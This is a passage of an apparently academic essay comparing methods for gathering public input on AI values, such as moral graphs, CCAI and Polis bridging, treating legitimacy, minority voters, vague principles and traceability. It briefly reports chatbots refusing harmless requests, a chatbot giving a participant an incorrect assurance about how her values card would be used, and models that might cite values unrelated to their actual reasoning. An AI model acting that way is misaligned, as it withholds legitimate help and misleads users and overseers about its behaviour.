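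Gabriel co-wrote these studies, and they support his view that a fair procedure can change what people choose. They also suggest that a survey of people who know how a rule will affect them partly measures their interests. None of the methods in the other three sources controls for this.

### How participants judged Moral Graph Elicitation

The most direct evidence on legitimacy comes from Klingefjord and colleagues' trial of Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) with 500 Americans, recruited through the survey platform Prolific to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Of the participants, 89.1 percent said they felt well represented by the process, about 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. Asked about the merging of similar cards, 95 percent felt that the merged value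 represented them well.

For comparison, they ran two consultations on Polis, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. The first replicated CCAI, using the original question, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", and the first 25 of the original seed statements. The second asked how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, one of MGE's scenarios. Its seed statements were the first 25 replies that MGE participants had typed to the chatbot. All groups answered questions on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. MGE scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant, including whether people trusted the process and whether their submissions expressed what they cared about.

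The second consultation is the better comparison because it holds the topic fixed. But its seed statements were first reactions, which an MGE interview is designed to improve on, and the Polis voters had no interviewer to help them do that. An MGE participant can also keep editing a card until it seems right. People who have spent a quarter of an hour on a description of their own values are very likely to think it captures them better than a list of strangers' statements. The result does show that people like being interviewed this way, which matters if a company wants them to take part. It is weaker evidence that the finished graph represents them better than the finished list of principles would.

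The researchers also showed each MGE participant their own value next to two neighbors in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position. According to the main text, 89 percent agreed that it had. The abstract says instead that 89 percent thought "the final moral graph was fair", although the question was about only a few of its 85 values.

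In Appendix A.4, the researchers give a third description. They write that they asked people whose value was "less wise" whether they endorsed the winning value *ahead of their own*, and that in 89 percent of cases they did. The appendix refers back to the same part of the main text, so this is presumably the same result, but the question and the group asked are different. A parent whose card was about discipline might think it fair, given how everyone voted, that discipline ranks below curiosity, and still believe in discipline. Endorsing curiosity ahead of discipline would mean that the parent had been persuaded, not just that they accepted the vote.

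The difference matters because the paper relies on the stronger reading. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that people could one day check the moral reasoning of a system wiser than they are, partly because participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than their own. If participants only thought their value's position was fair, the study doesn't show this. The main text describes the procedure in more detail, so its version seems safer to use.

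They acknowledge that they didn't measure legitimacy fully. On the input side, they did not ask whether people felt an appropriate group had been consulted, which is half of their definition of input legitimacy. On the output side, they collected opinions only about the graph. They write that full output legitimacy would also have to consider what people think of the behavior of models trained on the graph, and the social effects of those models.

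Their criterion also refers to the people a model affects, but they surveyed the people who took part. Someone who spends fifteen minutes on a process and gets a friendly summary of their values may well think better of it than someone who reads about it in a newspaper. A direct test would be to show the finished graph to people who didn't help make it. Representative samples don't entirely remove the problem. According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its grant program, some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was correlated with more support for how AI models behave.

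### A process that the company can ignore

A company could pay for a consultation with a representative sample, in which everybody learns something and 95 percent of participants would take part again, then read the results and still do what it had already planned.

This consultation could satisfy OpenAI's factors but not the Collective Intelligence Project. It also fares badly under Gabriel and Keeling's argument, because the company, rather than the fair process, decided which of the public's principles would govern the model.

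The Institute's criterion rules out the imaginary consultation, because Klingefjord and colleagues want people to endorse the values *used to align the model*. If the company never uses the moral graph, people's endorsement of it has no bearing on the values in the product. A survey taken at the end of the interview doesn't rule the consultation out, because nobody knows at that point whether the company will use the graph.

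A measure of how much authority the company has handed over would reveal this. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed one in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024). Their Democracy Levels framework grades how democratically an organization makes decisions in a given domain. At the bottom, the organization decides alone. At higher levels, a public process informs the organization's decisions, and at still higher levels that process makes decisions that bind the organization. Near the top, the organization also gives up control over which questions go to the public.

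CCAI and OpenAI's 2025 survey would both rank near the bottom of such a scale, one step above a company that consults nobody, because in both the company kept the final decision. How participants felt about either project would not change its rank.

Because the framework rates one domain at a time, a company could reach a high level by holding a binding vote on something minor, such as its chatbot's use of emoji. The rating would be informative only for a decision the company cares about, such as whether to release a model. A binding vote can also be unfair. If it were held among a few hundred enthusiasts, it would give real power to the wrong people, so measuring how much authority a process has can't replace checking who took part.

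The results of public input should not necessarily always bind the company. A representative sample could vote for a rule that treats a religious minority badly, and the company would be right to refuse to adopt it. One could ask the company to publish its reasons whenever it departs from a result, and to let someone outside the company judge them. This would give the public less power than a binding vote, but considerably more than most consultations have offered so far.

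### People who lose the vote

The second difficulty remains even when the company does exactly as it is told. One of OpenAI's ten grant teams, Collective Dialogues, developed policies for AI assistants by alternating between public discussion and drafting. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, every guideline the team produced with US participants had the support of over 72 percent of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans. These included guidelines on vaccine information, a subject that divides Americans.

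The same team found that every session contained a small group who felt strongly that it was always wrong to restrict an assistant from answering certain questions. Because the group was small, majority voting produced outcomes that its members strongly disagreed with.

These two findings are compatible. With 72 percent support in each party, up to 28 percent of each could be opposed. If the people who oppose restrictions are spread evenly across the three parties, a breakdown by party won't reveal them as a group. They share a conviction about free access to information, but nobody sorted participants by it. Agreement across party lines is therefore poor evidence that no minority objects to a policy, even though it is good evidence that the policy isn't partisan.

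Bridging has the same weakness. Suppose Polis finds two opinion groups, and 8 percent of each group strongly rejects a rule that everyone else mildly supports. The group-aware consensus is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, which is above CCAI's cut-off of 0.723, so the rule goes into the constitution. The dissenters are too few to form their own group, and a "disagree" vote counts the same however strongly the person feels.

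A minority that does form a group is better off, but bridging mainly gives it a veto. It can keep out statements it opposes, but it can't get its own statements in unless the other group agrees. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) reports that the two opinion groups in CCAI disagreed over whether an AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and whether it should actively address and rectify historical injustices. People who care most about these demands get little from a rule that selects for agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues list the statement about historical injustices among the "shared" values that CCAI identified, which seems to be a mistake if the groups were split on it.

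MGE gives a minority no formal veto, and an edge needs only a majority, so a committed minority can lose there as well. Klingefjord and colleagues expect this less often, because many conflicts disappear once people say which context they have in mind or somebody finds a value that balances the two sides. Where neither works, they leave the conflict out of the graph, which they say happened about 4 percent of the time. The model then has discretion, which may or may not suit the minority.

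They also accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and have no balancing value. They expect these to show up as cycles, in which participants judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. For such cases they suggest separate, personalized models or another method such as voting. But a majority that simply outnumbers a minority creates an ordinary edge instead of a cycle, and the graph doesn't distinguish that edge from one that nobody objected to.

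Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably worse for minorities than any of these. Schuster and Kilov quote a 2023 review in which Casper, Davies and colleagues observe that current techniques treat differences between raters as noise. A single reward model has to predict one score for everybody, so "when preferences differ, the majority wins". There is no published list of the losing views, whereas anyone can look up which statements failed on Polis.

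OpenAI's grant teams tried two remedies. The Inclusive.AI team compared voting mechanisms and found that people saw a method as fairer and more democratic if it let them express how strongly they felt while giving everyone an equal say. The Generative Social Choice team devised a way to select a few positions that together show the range of opinion. If a fifth of participants share a view, they could get one statement out of five instead of none. This works well for a report to policymakers, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that has to either answer a question or refuse, unless the answer can differ between users.

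Counting how strongly people feel helps the people in the Collective Dialogues sessions, but strength of feeling perhaps should not always decide the matter. A group may feel strongly because a rule restricts its own members, for example by stopping the assistant from discussing their religion with them. Another group may feel just as strongly about what the assistant tells other people. Weighting votes by intensity treats the two groups alike. Most people would probably say the first group has the better claim, but no voting rule provides that judgment about what people owe each other.

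The principles in the veil-of-ignorance studies would protect some minorities regardless of their size, because they give priority to the worst-off. But people who lose a vote aren't always badly off. A wealthy, healthy person may object to an assistant's restrictions and be outvoted.

Very general principles can conceal disagreement between a majority and a minority. *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, a critique of the grant program, notes that most of the teams aimed to produce general statements for AI to follow, and that it is often unclear what to do when two of these conflict. A majority and a minority can both vote for "respect people's freedom" and "prevent harm", and the result will look like consensus even if they disagree about which matters more. Whoever later decides which principle takes priority in a given case then settles that disagreement in favor of one side.

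### Whether taking part justifies anything

Some philosophers doubt that participation, even when done well, makes a model's behavior more legitimate, at least with current techniques. The discussion so far has assumed that it does.

Schuster and Kilov use legitimacy in the justified sense. They ask whether everyone affected by an AI system that makes morally controversial decisions on a large scale has good reason to accept those decisions. They limit the question to people who disagree *reasonably*, meaning that their moral views are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance. Their standard is fairly low, since a person needs only some good reason to accept a decision and may also have good reasons against it.

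Such a reason could be *epistemic*, meaning that the system is likely to be morally right, as a surgeon is likely to be right about surgery. Or it could be *political*, meaning that the decision came from a democratic procedure, as when someone accepts the result of an election that their candidate lost. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI provide neither kind of reason.

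The epistemic case for asking the public usually rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and that each independently has a chance $p$ of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to choose the answer that individual voters tend to choose, whether or not that answer is right.

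Schuster and Kilov point out that nobody can check which of these situations applies to a moral controversy. If a face-recognition system identifies the person in a blurred photograph, somebody can find out who it was, but there is no such check on whether self-driving cars should protect the young at the expense of the old. A society that undervalues old people could get this wrong, and a system trained on its judgments would learn the error.

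On the political side, they argue that people who supply moral judgments as training data aren't really voting, because they don't know in advance what policy the system will learn and can't tell afterwards how their answers affected it. By contrast, voters in a referendum on whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on a transplant list know what they are voting for.

CCAI is harder to criticize, because participants voted on principles written in plain English. Schuster and Kilov accept that the choice of principles could be democratic, but they object to the next step, when training turns the principles into behavior. They imagine that the public, after proper deliberation, votes for a constitution for a system that advises judges on sentencing. The trained system then recommends long prison terms for minor drug offenses, because it has learned to interpret "the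 common good" that way. Participants could neither foresee this nor find out exactly how it happened, so on this view their vote doesn't give them a political reason to accept the result.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this mixes up the normative and technical parts of alignment. Crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI are ways of solving the technical problem. The training would be the same whether experts or the public wrote the constitution. So showing that these techniques aren't democratic procedures doesn't show that democratic approaches fail.

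The reply answers a sweeping version of the objection. If the public chose the raters' instructions after a fair debate, it would be odd to call the result undemocratic merely because the raters' task isn't an election. But the reply doesn't answer the sentencing example, in which the public has already solved the normative problem democratically. The complaint there is that a legitimate choice of principles doesn't automatically make the resulting behavior legitimate, even if the step between them is called technical. Legislation has a similar gap, since voters can't foresee how courts will apply a law, but people generally tolerate it because judges give reasons and litigants can appeal.

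Schuster and Kilov think AI systems could be acceptable in the way that unelected officials are, if they are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasonable justifications for their decisions, so that people can contest those decisions and get recourse. The justifications would have to reflect how the system really reached its decision. Under this proposal, public consultation before training matters less than what people can do after a bad decision.

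Steingrüber and Baum also have doubts about democratic approaches, which they compare with "epistocratic" ones, in which moral theories or experts determine the constraints. Because reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer, nobody can justify a model's values simply by showing that they are correct. Democratic approaches try to offer a political justification instead.

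Steingrüber and Baum think it is difficult to defend democratic procedures by their results. The jury theorem assumes independent and competent voters, which is rarely realistic, and it could equally be used to defend a panel of experts. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated asking the public. Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user because of its constraints, whoever set those constraints has restricted what the user can do.

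For this argument to favor democracy, its defenders have to show that alignment can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts have no other way to prevent or justify it. Steingrüber and Baum find a problem with each claim:

- A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat in person, isn't being coerced, any more than a customer of a vegan supermarket is.
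- Democracy may not be the only possible justification. There are decision rules for acting under moral uncertainty, which weigh each moral theory by how plausible it is.
- A democratic process needs rules, such as equal votes or inclusive debate. These rest on values that someone could reasonably reject, so the process needs a justification before it can provide one.
- Everyone might agree only on a minimal set of constraints. Somebody would then have to add more, and the threat of coercion would return.
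- Experts could also prevent coercion by making sure that several differently aligned systems are always available.

The point about rules is also a problem for Gabriel and Keeling, because their argument depends on people who disagree about values recognizing the same process as fair. They could answer that people who disagree about abortion often agree that everyone should have one vote. This seems true of many disputes within a democracy but less true across the world. Agreeing on equal votes also doesn't settle whether to use bridging, majority voting or wisdom judgments, which can give different results.

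Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on either experts or the public alone may not be enough. For at least some uses, they suggest combining expert judgment with targeted public input, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against all systems being aligned in the same way. Competition could thus achieve some of what others expect from consultation. A person who lost a vote on how one company's assistant behaves has much less reason to complain if a rival's assistant behaves differently.

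Letting people choose among AI assistants protects mainly those who use them. Job applicants don't choose the software that employers use to screen them, and defendants don't choose the system that advises the judge. Schuster and Kilov worry most about cases like these, where a right to be given reasons and to appeal would probably help an outvoted minority more than another product to switch to.

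## Specific guidance, new situations and traceable decisions

Someone who appeals against an AI system's decision needs to know which rule or value led to it. That may be impossible if the rules were general enough to allow several decisions, or if nobody kept a record of where the rules came from. The proposers use many easily confused terms for what they want here.

### Seven words for useful guidance

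OpenAI wanted public input to be *actionable*, meaning that someone could use the information it produces. It also encouraged grant teams to choose questions that called for a nuanced policy rather than a simple yes or no. Klingefjord and colleagues want an alignment target to be *fine-grained*, so that it is clear which values apply in which circumstances and what behavior fits them. A result can have either property without the other. "Never give medical advice" is actionable, since a developer can train a model to refuse, but it applies equally to a question about a sore throat and one about an overdose. The values card "Igniting Curiosity" is much more specific, but its guidance is to look for moments when the user's eyes light up, which is of little use to the developer of a text-only chatbot.

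Gabriel wants principles to be both concrete and comprehensive. A rule about one prescription drug is too narrow, and "always do the right thing" is too vague. More recently, he has said that fair processes would yield principles sensitive to context, which brings him closer to the Institute's position.

Guidance is *generalizable* if it is useful in situations nobody has seen before. Even comprehensive guidance can fail to be generalizable, because a company could write ten thousand rules, one for each situation it knows about, and still have none that helps in a new one.

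The Institute calls a target *auditable* if people can explore how it came about and easily find out which values were relevant to a particular answer. OpenAI uses *legible* for a process that is easy to understand and trust. A process can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Its public records may be complete but understandable only to a statistician, or, like drawing lots, it may be easy to understand but leave no reasons to examine. Legibility also combines understanding with trust, although people often trust processes they don't understand.

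| Criterion | Proposer | A possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actionable | OpenAI | Ask developers to turn the result into a change to a model |
| Fine-grained | Klingefjord and colleagues | Give several people the same user message and see whether they pick the same value and the same answer |
| Concrete | Gabriel | See how many different answers the principles still allow |
| Comprehensive | Gabriel | Count the situations in which no principle applies |
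| Generalizable | Klingefjord and colleagues | Use the values in situations that nobody considered when writing them |
| Auditable | Klingefjord and colleagues | Pick an answer and try to work back to the people behind it |
| Legible | OpenAI | Ask outsiders to explain the process, and separately whether they trust it |

### The argument that constitutions are too vague

Klingefjord and colleagues observe that people develop new values when they learn new roles. Someone who becomes a doctor, for example, comes to value a good bedside manner and informed consent, and these values aren't simply applications of a general rule. Chatbots advise doctors, parents and angry couples, so they need similarly specific values. A short constitution doesn't supply them, and when several of its principles apply to one answer, nothing in the text determines which has priority. Klingefjord and colleagues think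 that reliance on vague principles also explains some familiar chatbot faults, such as refusing harmless requests that sound harmful.

Their examples, from Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI), include the statement "The AI should not give advice" and one of the resulting principles, which was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". They see this vagueness as a failure of bridging, which tends to push vague comments to the top. That is plausible, because every group is more likely to agree with a statement when it is unclear what the statement rules out.

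These examples have different faults, though. "The most good qualities" rules out almost nothing. "The AI should not give advice" is quite clear (a chatbot that suggests talking to a child's teacher has broken it), but it is a bad rule for many conversations. Stating it more precisely wouldn't help, but limiting it to certain contexts might.

The paper also compares two versions of a conversation with a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin. In one, Claude 2.1 picks the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. It picks one against giving the impression of medical authority and later, when the parent feels overwhelmed, one in favor of "life, liberty, and personal security". Its replies are cautious and generic. In the other, GPT-4 looks up values cards that suit each moment and reasons about which items on them apply.

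It is hard to see what "life, liberty, and personal security" requires here, but the principle about medical authority had an obvious effect, because the model kept declining to give medical advice. The comparison also uses two different models and a single conversation. The main text attributes the principles to Anthropic's constitution and the caption attributes them to CCAI, so the example may not be evidence about publicly written principles.

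Values cards distinguish between values that a one-word principle groups together. The paper shows three cards that someone might call "honesty". One is about qualifying claims to fit the evidence, another is about choosing words that the listener won't misinterpret, and the third is about whether what one says feels true to oneself. People who vote for "the AI should be honest" could have any of these in mind.

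Still, Klingefjord and colleagues go too far when they write that the items on their cards are never nebulous. The "Inspiring Discipline" card is meant to make a chatbot consider role models who embody discipline, without specifying which ones or how strict a parent should be. A card narrows what the model should pay attention to, but the model still has to decide what to say.

They also consider leaving the target vague and relying on the model's own sense of what is wise in each context. They admit that this could work, but object that nobody could then know which values the model was using, or make sure that they were the best values instead of average or biased ones. So the case for a fine-grained target depends partly on auditability, because even if a very capable model applied "be wise" extremely well, people could not check that it had.

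### What a vague text is good for

One reply is that vagueness lets people who disagree accept a common text. A supporter and an opponent of assisted dying can both vote for "the assistant should respect the dignity of patients". If the text had to settle what dignity requires at the end of life, they would probably not agree on any text. A vague principle gives them a starting point, and they can argue about hard cases as they arise.

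The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of *incompletely theorized agreements*, as Caputo (2024) explains it in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, is nearly the reverse of this reply. Sunstein emphasizes that people can agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. Two people may agree that an assistant shouldn't help a user read a partner's private messages, one because privacy is a right and the other because spying ruins relationships. Sunstein accepts that some agreement on general matters is possible and necessary, but he worries that announcing general principles can suppress other views. This supports collecting decisions about cases more than it supports a vague constitution.

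The reply therefore has to rest on what happens after people adopt the text. When a country's constitution is vague, judges decide what it requires, publish their reasons and can be overruled. When an AI constitution is vague, the model that applies its principles during training makes those decisions thousands of times without a hearing. The people who voted for "dignity" have postponed their disagreement, and neither side has much influence over how it gets resolved. A vague text is a reasonable compromise if the people who accept it have some control over its later interpretation.

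Klingefjord and colleagues would still object, because they want it to be easy to verify which group of people shares a value, and this isn't possible when each member may mean something different by it.

General principles can also capture concerns that people rarely raise when they rate answers, a use that doesn't depend on compromise. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) distinguish *contextual* principles, which come from people's experience of using a model, from *general* principles, which come from their concerns about what a model might do. They compared the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another with what people wrote when asked which principles AI should follow. The reasons were mostly about direct and correct answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. Companies have already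 trained models not to produce vile answers, so people who rate ordinary answers rarely see any to object to.

A moral graph could have a similar gap. Its values come from scenarios that the organizers choose, and if nobody thinks to include a user who wants help stalking a former partner, the graph may contain little about such requests. A general principle against helping people harm others would cover this case, even if it left borderline cases open. Bell and colleagues therefore use both kinds of principle.

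### How much is left to whoever applies the principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much general principles leave open. They used 21 of CCAI's seed statements as principles and applied them to two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. HH is the harmlessness part of an Anthropic collection, and PKU is also about safety. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favored.

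Write $p_c = 1$ if principle $c$ favors the second answer, $-1$ if it favors the first, and $0$ if it favors neither. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three categories:

- *Conflict*: at least two principles favor different answers.
- *Indifference*: no principle favors either answer.
- *Consensus*: at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Somebody then has to decide which principle matters more, and Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to do so *alignment discretion*. Indifference leaves even more freedom, because the principles give no reason to choose either answer.

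They measure how people or models use this freedom in two main ways. *Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus cases in which a judge $a$ picks the answer that the principles don't favor:

$$\text{DA}(a) = \Pr(a \text{ picks the other answer} \mid \text{consensus})$$

*Principle supremacy* is how often a judge sides with principle $c$ when it conflicts with principle $c'$:

$$\text{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = \Pr(p_a = p_c \mid p_c\, p_{c'} = -1)$$

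Here $p_a$ is the judge's own preference, and both measures leave out pairs on which the judge has no preference. Buyl and colleagues use the supremacy scores to rank the principles for each judge, much as chess ratings rank players from the results of their games. The distance between two judges' rankings is the share of pairs of principles that they put in opposite orders, so two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 percent.

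| Judge | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Distance from human ranking, HH | Distance from human ranking, PKU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | — | — |
| Reward model (Llama-3) trained on their choices | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 after training with human feedback | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
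| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for what the 28.9 percent figure shows. The annotators weren't disobeying these 21 principles, which came from a later experiment and had never been given to them. Anthropic had largely let them use their own idea of what was harmful. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle that favors an answer and twenty that favor neither. Finally, GPT-4o's reading of the principles itself involves discretion, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o almost never disagrees with the consensus because the consensus comes from its own judgments.

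The Llama-3 reward model learned to rank the principles much as the annotators did, but the language model trained with it did not, and scored about the same after training as before. Annotators' judgment may therefore fail to reach a language model even when a reward model has captured it well. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the problem may be less severe now.

The human ranking for HH put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty near the top. Being helpful, obedient and protective of free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle took priority in every conflict. A public that voted for both free speech and avoiding racism would have had no say in how the two were ranked.

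Constitutional AI can leave the priority among principles partly to chance. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an earlier constitution, in which the model draws one principle at random each time it compares two answers. If "be helpful" and "avoid harm" favor different answers, the result depends on which principle the model draws.

More specific principles wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Buyl and colleagues point out that they may reduce conflict only by increasing indifference, because a narrow principle doesn't apply to most situations. The Institute faces this difficulty too, since a more specific target needs many more values to cover the same ground, and someone or something has to match each conversation to the right context.

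In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to give a more philosophical account of the same gap. Even a clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter and how much weight the principle has. If a user's request is ambiguous, a model might apply its principles by asking a question, attempting an answer, refusing, or offering something more limited. The choice can also affect later turns. For example, a model that declines to discuss Ritalin at the start has fewer options when the parent becomes desperate.

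Razeghi concludes that tests on prewritten answers can miss important failures, because they don't show what a model writes by itself. He limits the possible error with the *total variation distance*, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. If each response counts as either a failure or not, then

$$|R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{test}}| \le \text{TV}$$

where $R_{\text{own}}$ is the failure rate on the model's own responses, $R_{\text{test}}$ is the rate on the test's responses, and TV is the distance between the two sets of responses. With a distance of 0.3, a model that fails 2 percent of the time in the test could fail up to 32 percent of the time in use. It might also fail 2 percent of the time, since the bound is only a worst case. This limitation applies to the figures for language models in the table above, because Buyl and colleagues asked those models to choose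 between answers that others had written.

### Pairing rules with cases

Caputo proposes borrowing a solution from law. He draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, an ambulance, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Adding definitions doesn't end the problem, because the definitions contain words that also need defining. In Hart's account, judges decide the unclear cases by considering things like the rule's purpose. Their decisions become precedents, and over time people can predict how the rule will apply.

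Caputo thinks CCAI has rules but lacks cases that show how to apply them. He proposes that participants inclined to support a principle first see examples of it in use, written by a language model, and mark the ones that match what they mean. For the principle "The AI should not give advice", the examples might show a chatbot refusing to discuss Ritalin, recommend a recipe, or tell a user to call an ambulance. Many supporters would probably accept only the refusal about Ritalin, so the organizers would learn that people wanted a much narrower rule.

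The researchers would then look for people who chose different principles but judged the same cases the same way. Their shared judgments are Sunstein's agreements without a shared theory, and a model could learn from them directly.

Caputo had not tested this. He notes that a language model may produce mostly typical examples, when unusual ones are what clarify a rule. Someone would also have to decide how much weight a precedent has and what happens when two conflict. Cases also don't help much if people really disagree about the outcome.

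Klingefjord and colleagues object that existing work on case law for AI requires organizers to choose the experts in advance. The Case Law team in OpenAI's grant program did hold workshops with experts. The objection doesn't apply to Caputo's version, in which ordinary participants judge the cases. His proposal and Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) both have people think about concrete situations, but participants in MGE start with a situation and say what matters in it, while Caputo's start with a principle and decide which situations it covers. His proposal could improve a constitution considerably without replacing it with another data structure.

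### Do the cards apply to new situations?

MGE starts from particular scenarios, so the values it collects might be useful only in those scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants a mix of cards, some written for the scenario they had chosen and some for the other two. Participants selected the cards they thought would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They selected cards written for that scenario 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for the others 38.3 percent of the time.

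Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize. If the cards had been tied to the details of one scenario, participants should have avoided cards from other scenarios. Someone who thinks about how to advise a pregnant girl may well produce a value that also suits a parent with a difficult son, such as helping a person reach their own decision. Participants were also selective, passing over more than 60 percent of the cards they saw.

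The same numbers could mean that the cards are not very specific. "Be kind" would probably do equally well in all three scenarios, so doing equally well does not show that a card is fine-grained. If a card's scenario makes no difference to whether people choose it, knowing which scenario it came from does not help a developer decide where to use it.

The result would be much stronger evidence if the researchers had chosen the cards at random. Instead, they took the 12 cards with the highest rate of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by how close they were in meaning to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. A card from another scenario therefore appeared only if it resembled something the participant cared about. People who value independence saw cards about independence from all three scenarios and liked them about equally.

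A moral graph could still have both properties, because its contexts belong to the edges between cards, and a context such as "When advising someone in distress" can occur in many scenarios. The cards could be fairly general while the contexts provide the specific guidance. But the test compared scenarios, not contexts, so it doesn't show that the contexts provide this guidance. A better test would pick cards at random and measure whether people choose them more often when the context matches than when it doesn't. It could also include some of CCAI's general principles, to check whether values cards transfer any better than those principles.

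Klingefjord and colleagues also offer the Ritalin conversation as evidence of generalization. But one of their three scenarios was about a boy who refuses to do his homework, which is not very different from a boy who refuses his medication at school. They recognize that generalization to less similar situations could fail. Participants described what they would consider, and the best values for a human therapist may not be the best for an AI system in a similar role. An AI system can also talk with hundreds of millions of people, which no human has had to learn to do well.

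### Tracing a value, an answer and a decision

The Institute's ideal is that any user could trace something a model did back to the people whose values led to it. This involves several steps, and a good record of one doesn't guarantee good records of the others.

Values are the easiest to trace to their contributors. Klingefjord and colleagues report that they can follow each winning value in the moral graph back to what individual users wrote. A dataset of raters' comparisons is less traceable even if every rater is known, because a comparison doesn't include a reason. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user types a nonsense sentence and two chatbots politely ask what it means. The rater preferred the longer reply because the shorter one seemed dismissive, partly for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. From the comparison alone, one might guess that the rater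 preferred the longer reply for its detail.

A link between a value and its contributor can be misleading when a language model writes the value. The moral graph paper includes the full interview with a participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds. GPT-4 drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that it would be wrong to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in their faith. The chatbot answered that the card wouldn't guide its interactions with all users. When asked again whether the card was accurate, the participant replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended.

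The chatbot's assurance was wrong, since cards in a moral graph can guide a model's answers to anyone. The published interview also doesn't show a revised card that includes the participant's condition. So someone who traced "Religious Adherence" to its source would have to read the transcript to learn that the participant had rejected the phrase's most natural meaning. Publishing every transcript is hardly an option, though, when people have talked about their faith and their abortions.

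Merging similar cards adds another step, since a participant may see someone else's card instead of the one drafted from their own interview. Bell and colleagues go further and have a language model rewrite people's reasons as principles, group similar ones, and summarize the five most central in each group. No participant wrote or approved the final principles, though they may be good summaries. Errors can also enter earlier, during transcription. Rappler, a grant team that worked in the Philippines, found that speech recognition software had trouble with languages such as Tagalog, which made the record of what people said unreliable.

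Tracing an answer to a value is harder. In the Ritalin conversation, GPT-4 retrieved cards as it went, so there is a record of which cards it retrieved. That doesn't prove that the cards determined the answer, but a developer could check by removing a card and seeing whether the answer changes. If the developer instead trains the model on the graph, the model no longer retrieves cards. The developer can still see which card people or a language model used to rate each training example, but not which card influenced a new answer. The developer could train a model to cite a value with every answer, as a court cites precedents, but the model might learn to produce convincing citations that have little to do with how it reached the answer.

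The choice of test can also affect whether a change in a constitution's text shows up in a model's behavior. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study strongly preferred a constitution based on people's reasons and general values to one inferred from their preferences alone. Models trained on the two constitutions got similar benchmark scores, but when the researchers compared the models' answers, the model trained on the preferred constitution put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

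Even if every answer can be traced back to contributors, it could still be unclear who made the important decisions. In MGE, the organizers chose the scenarios, wrote the chatbot's instructions and decided that a majority was enough for an edge. When a small cycle appeared in the graph, they ignored its edges. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, company reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. None of these choices are visible in a finished graph or constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues did publish their software and prompts, and OpenAI had its grant teams document their work in "process cards" and "run reports", so outsiders can criticize some of these choices. Razeghi wants similar records of how principles are applied, with a reason whenever one principle overrides another.

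When a language model writes the cards and stories, organizers can keep the transcript, the prompts, the model version, each draft and every vote. This is more than most public consultations preserve. But organizers can't recover why the model produced one wording rather than another, or why it classed two cards as the same value. For an edge between two values, the votes show that most people thought a character in a particular story had become wiser, but not whether the same people would have connected the values without the story.

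People may trust the process anyway. The Collective Dialogues team found that the public saw a process as trustworthy and legitimate if it combined AI with non-AI steps, such as experts editing the AI's drafts or a final vote. A final vote makes a process easier to follow and lets people reject a bad text. But voters can't restore a condition like "only with fellow Christians" if they never learn that someone asked for it.

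## Resistance to manipulation and the treatment of political conviction

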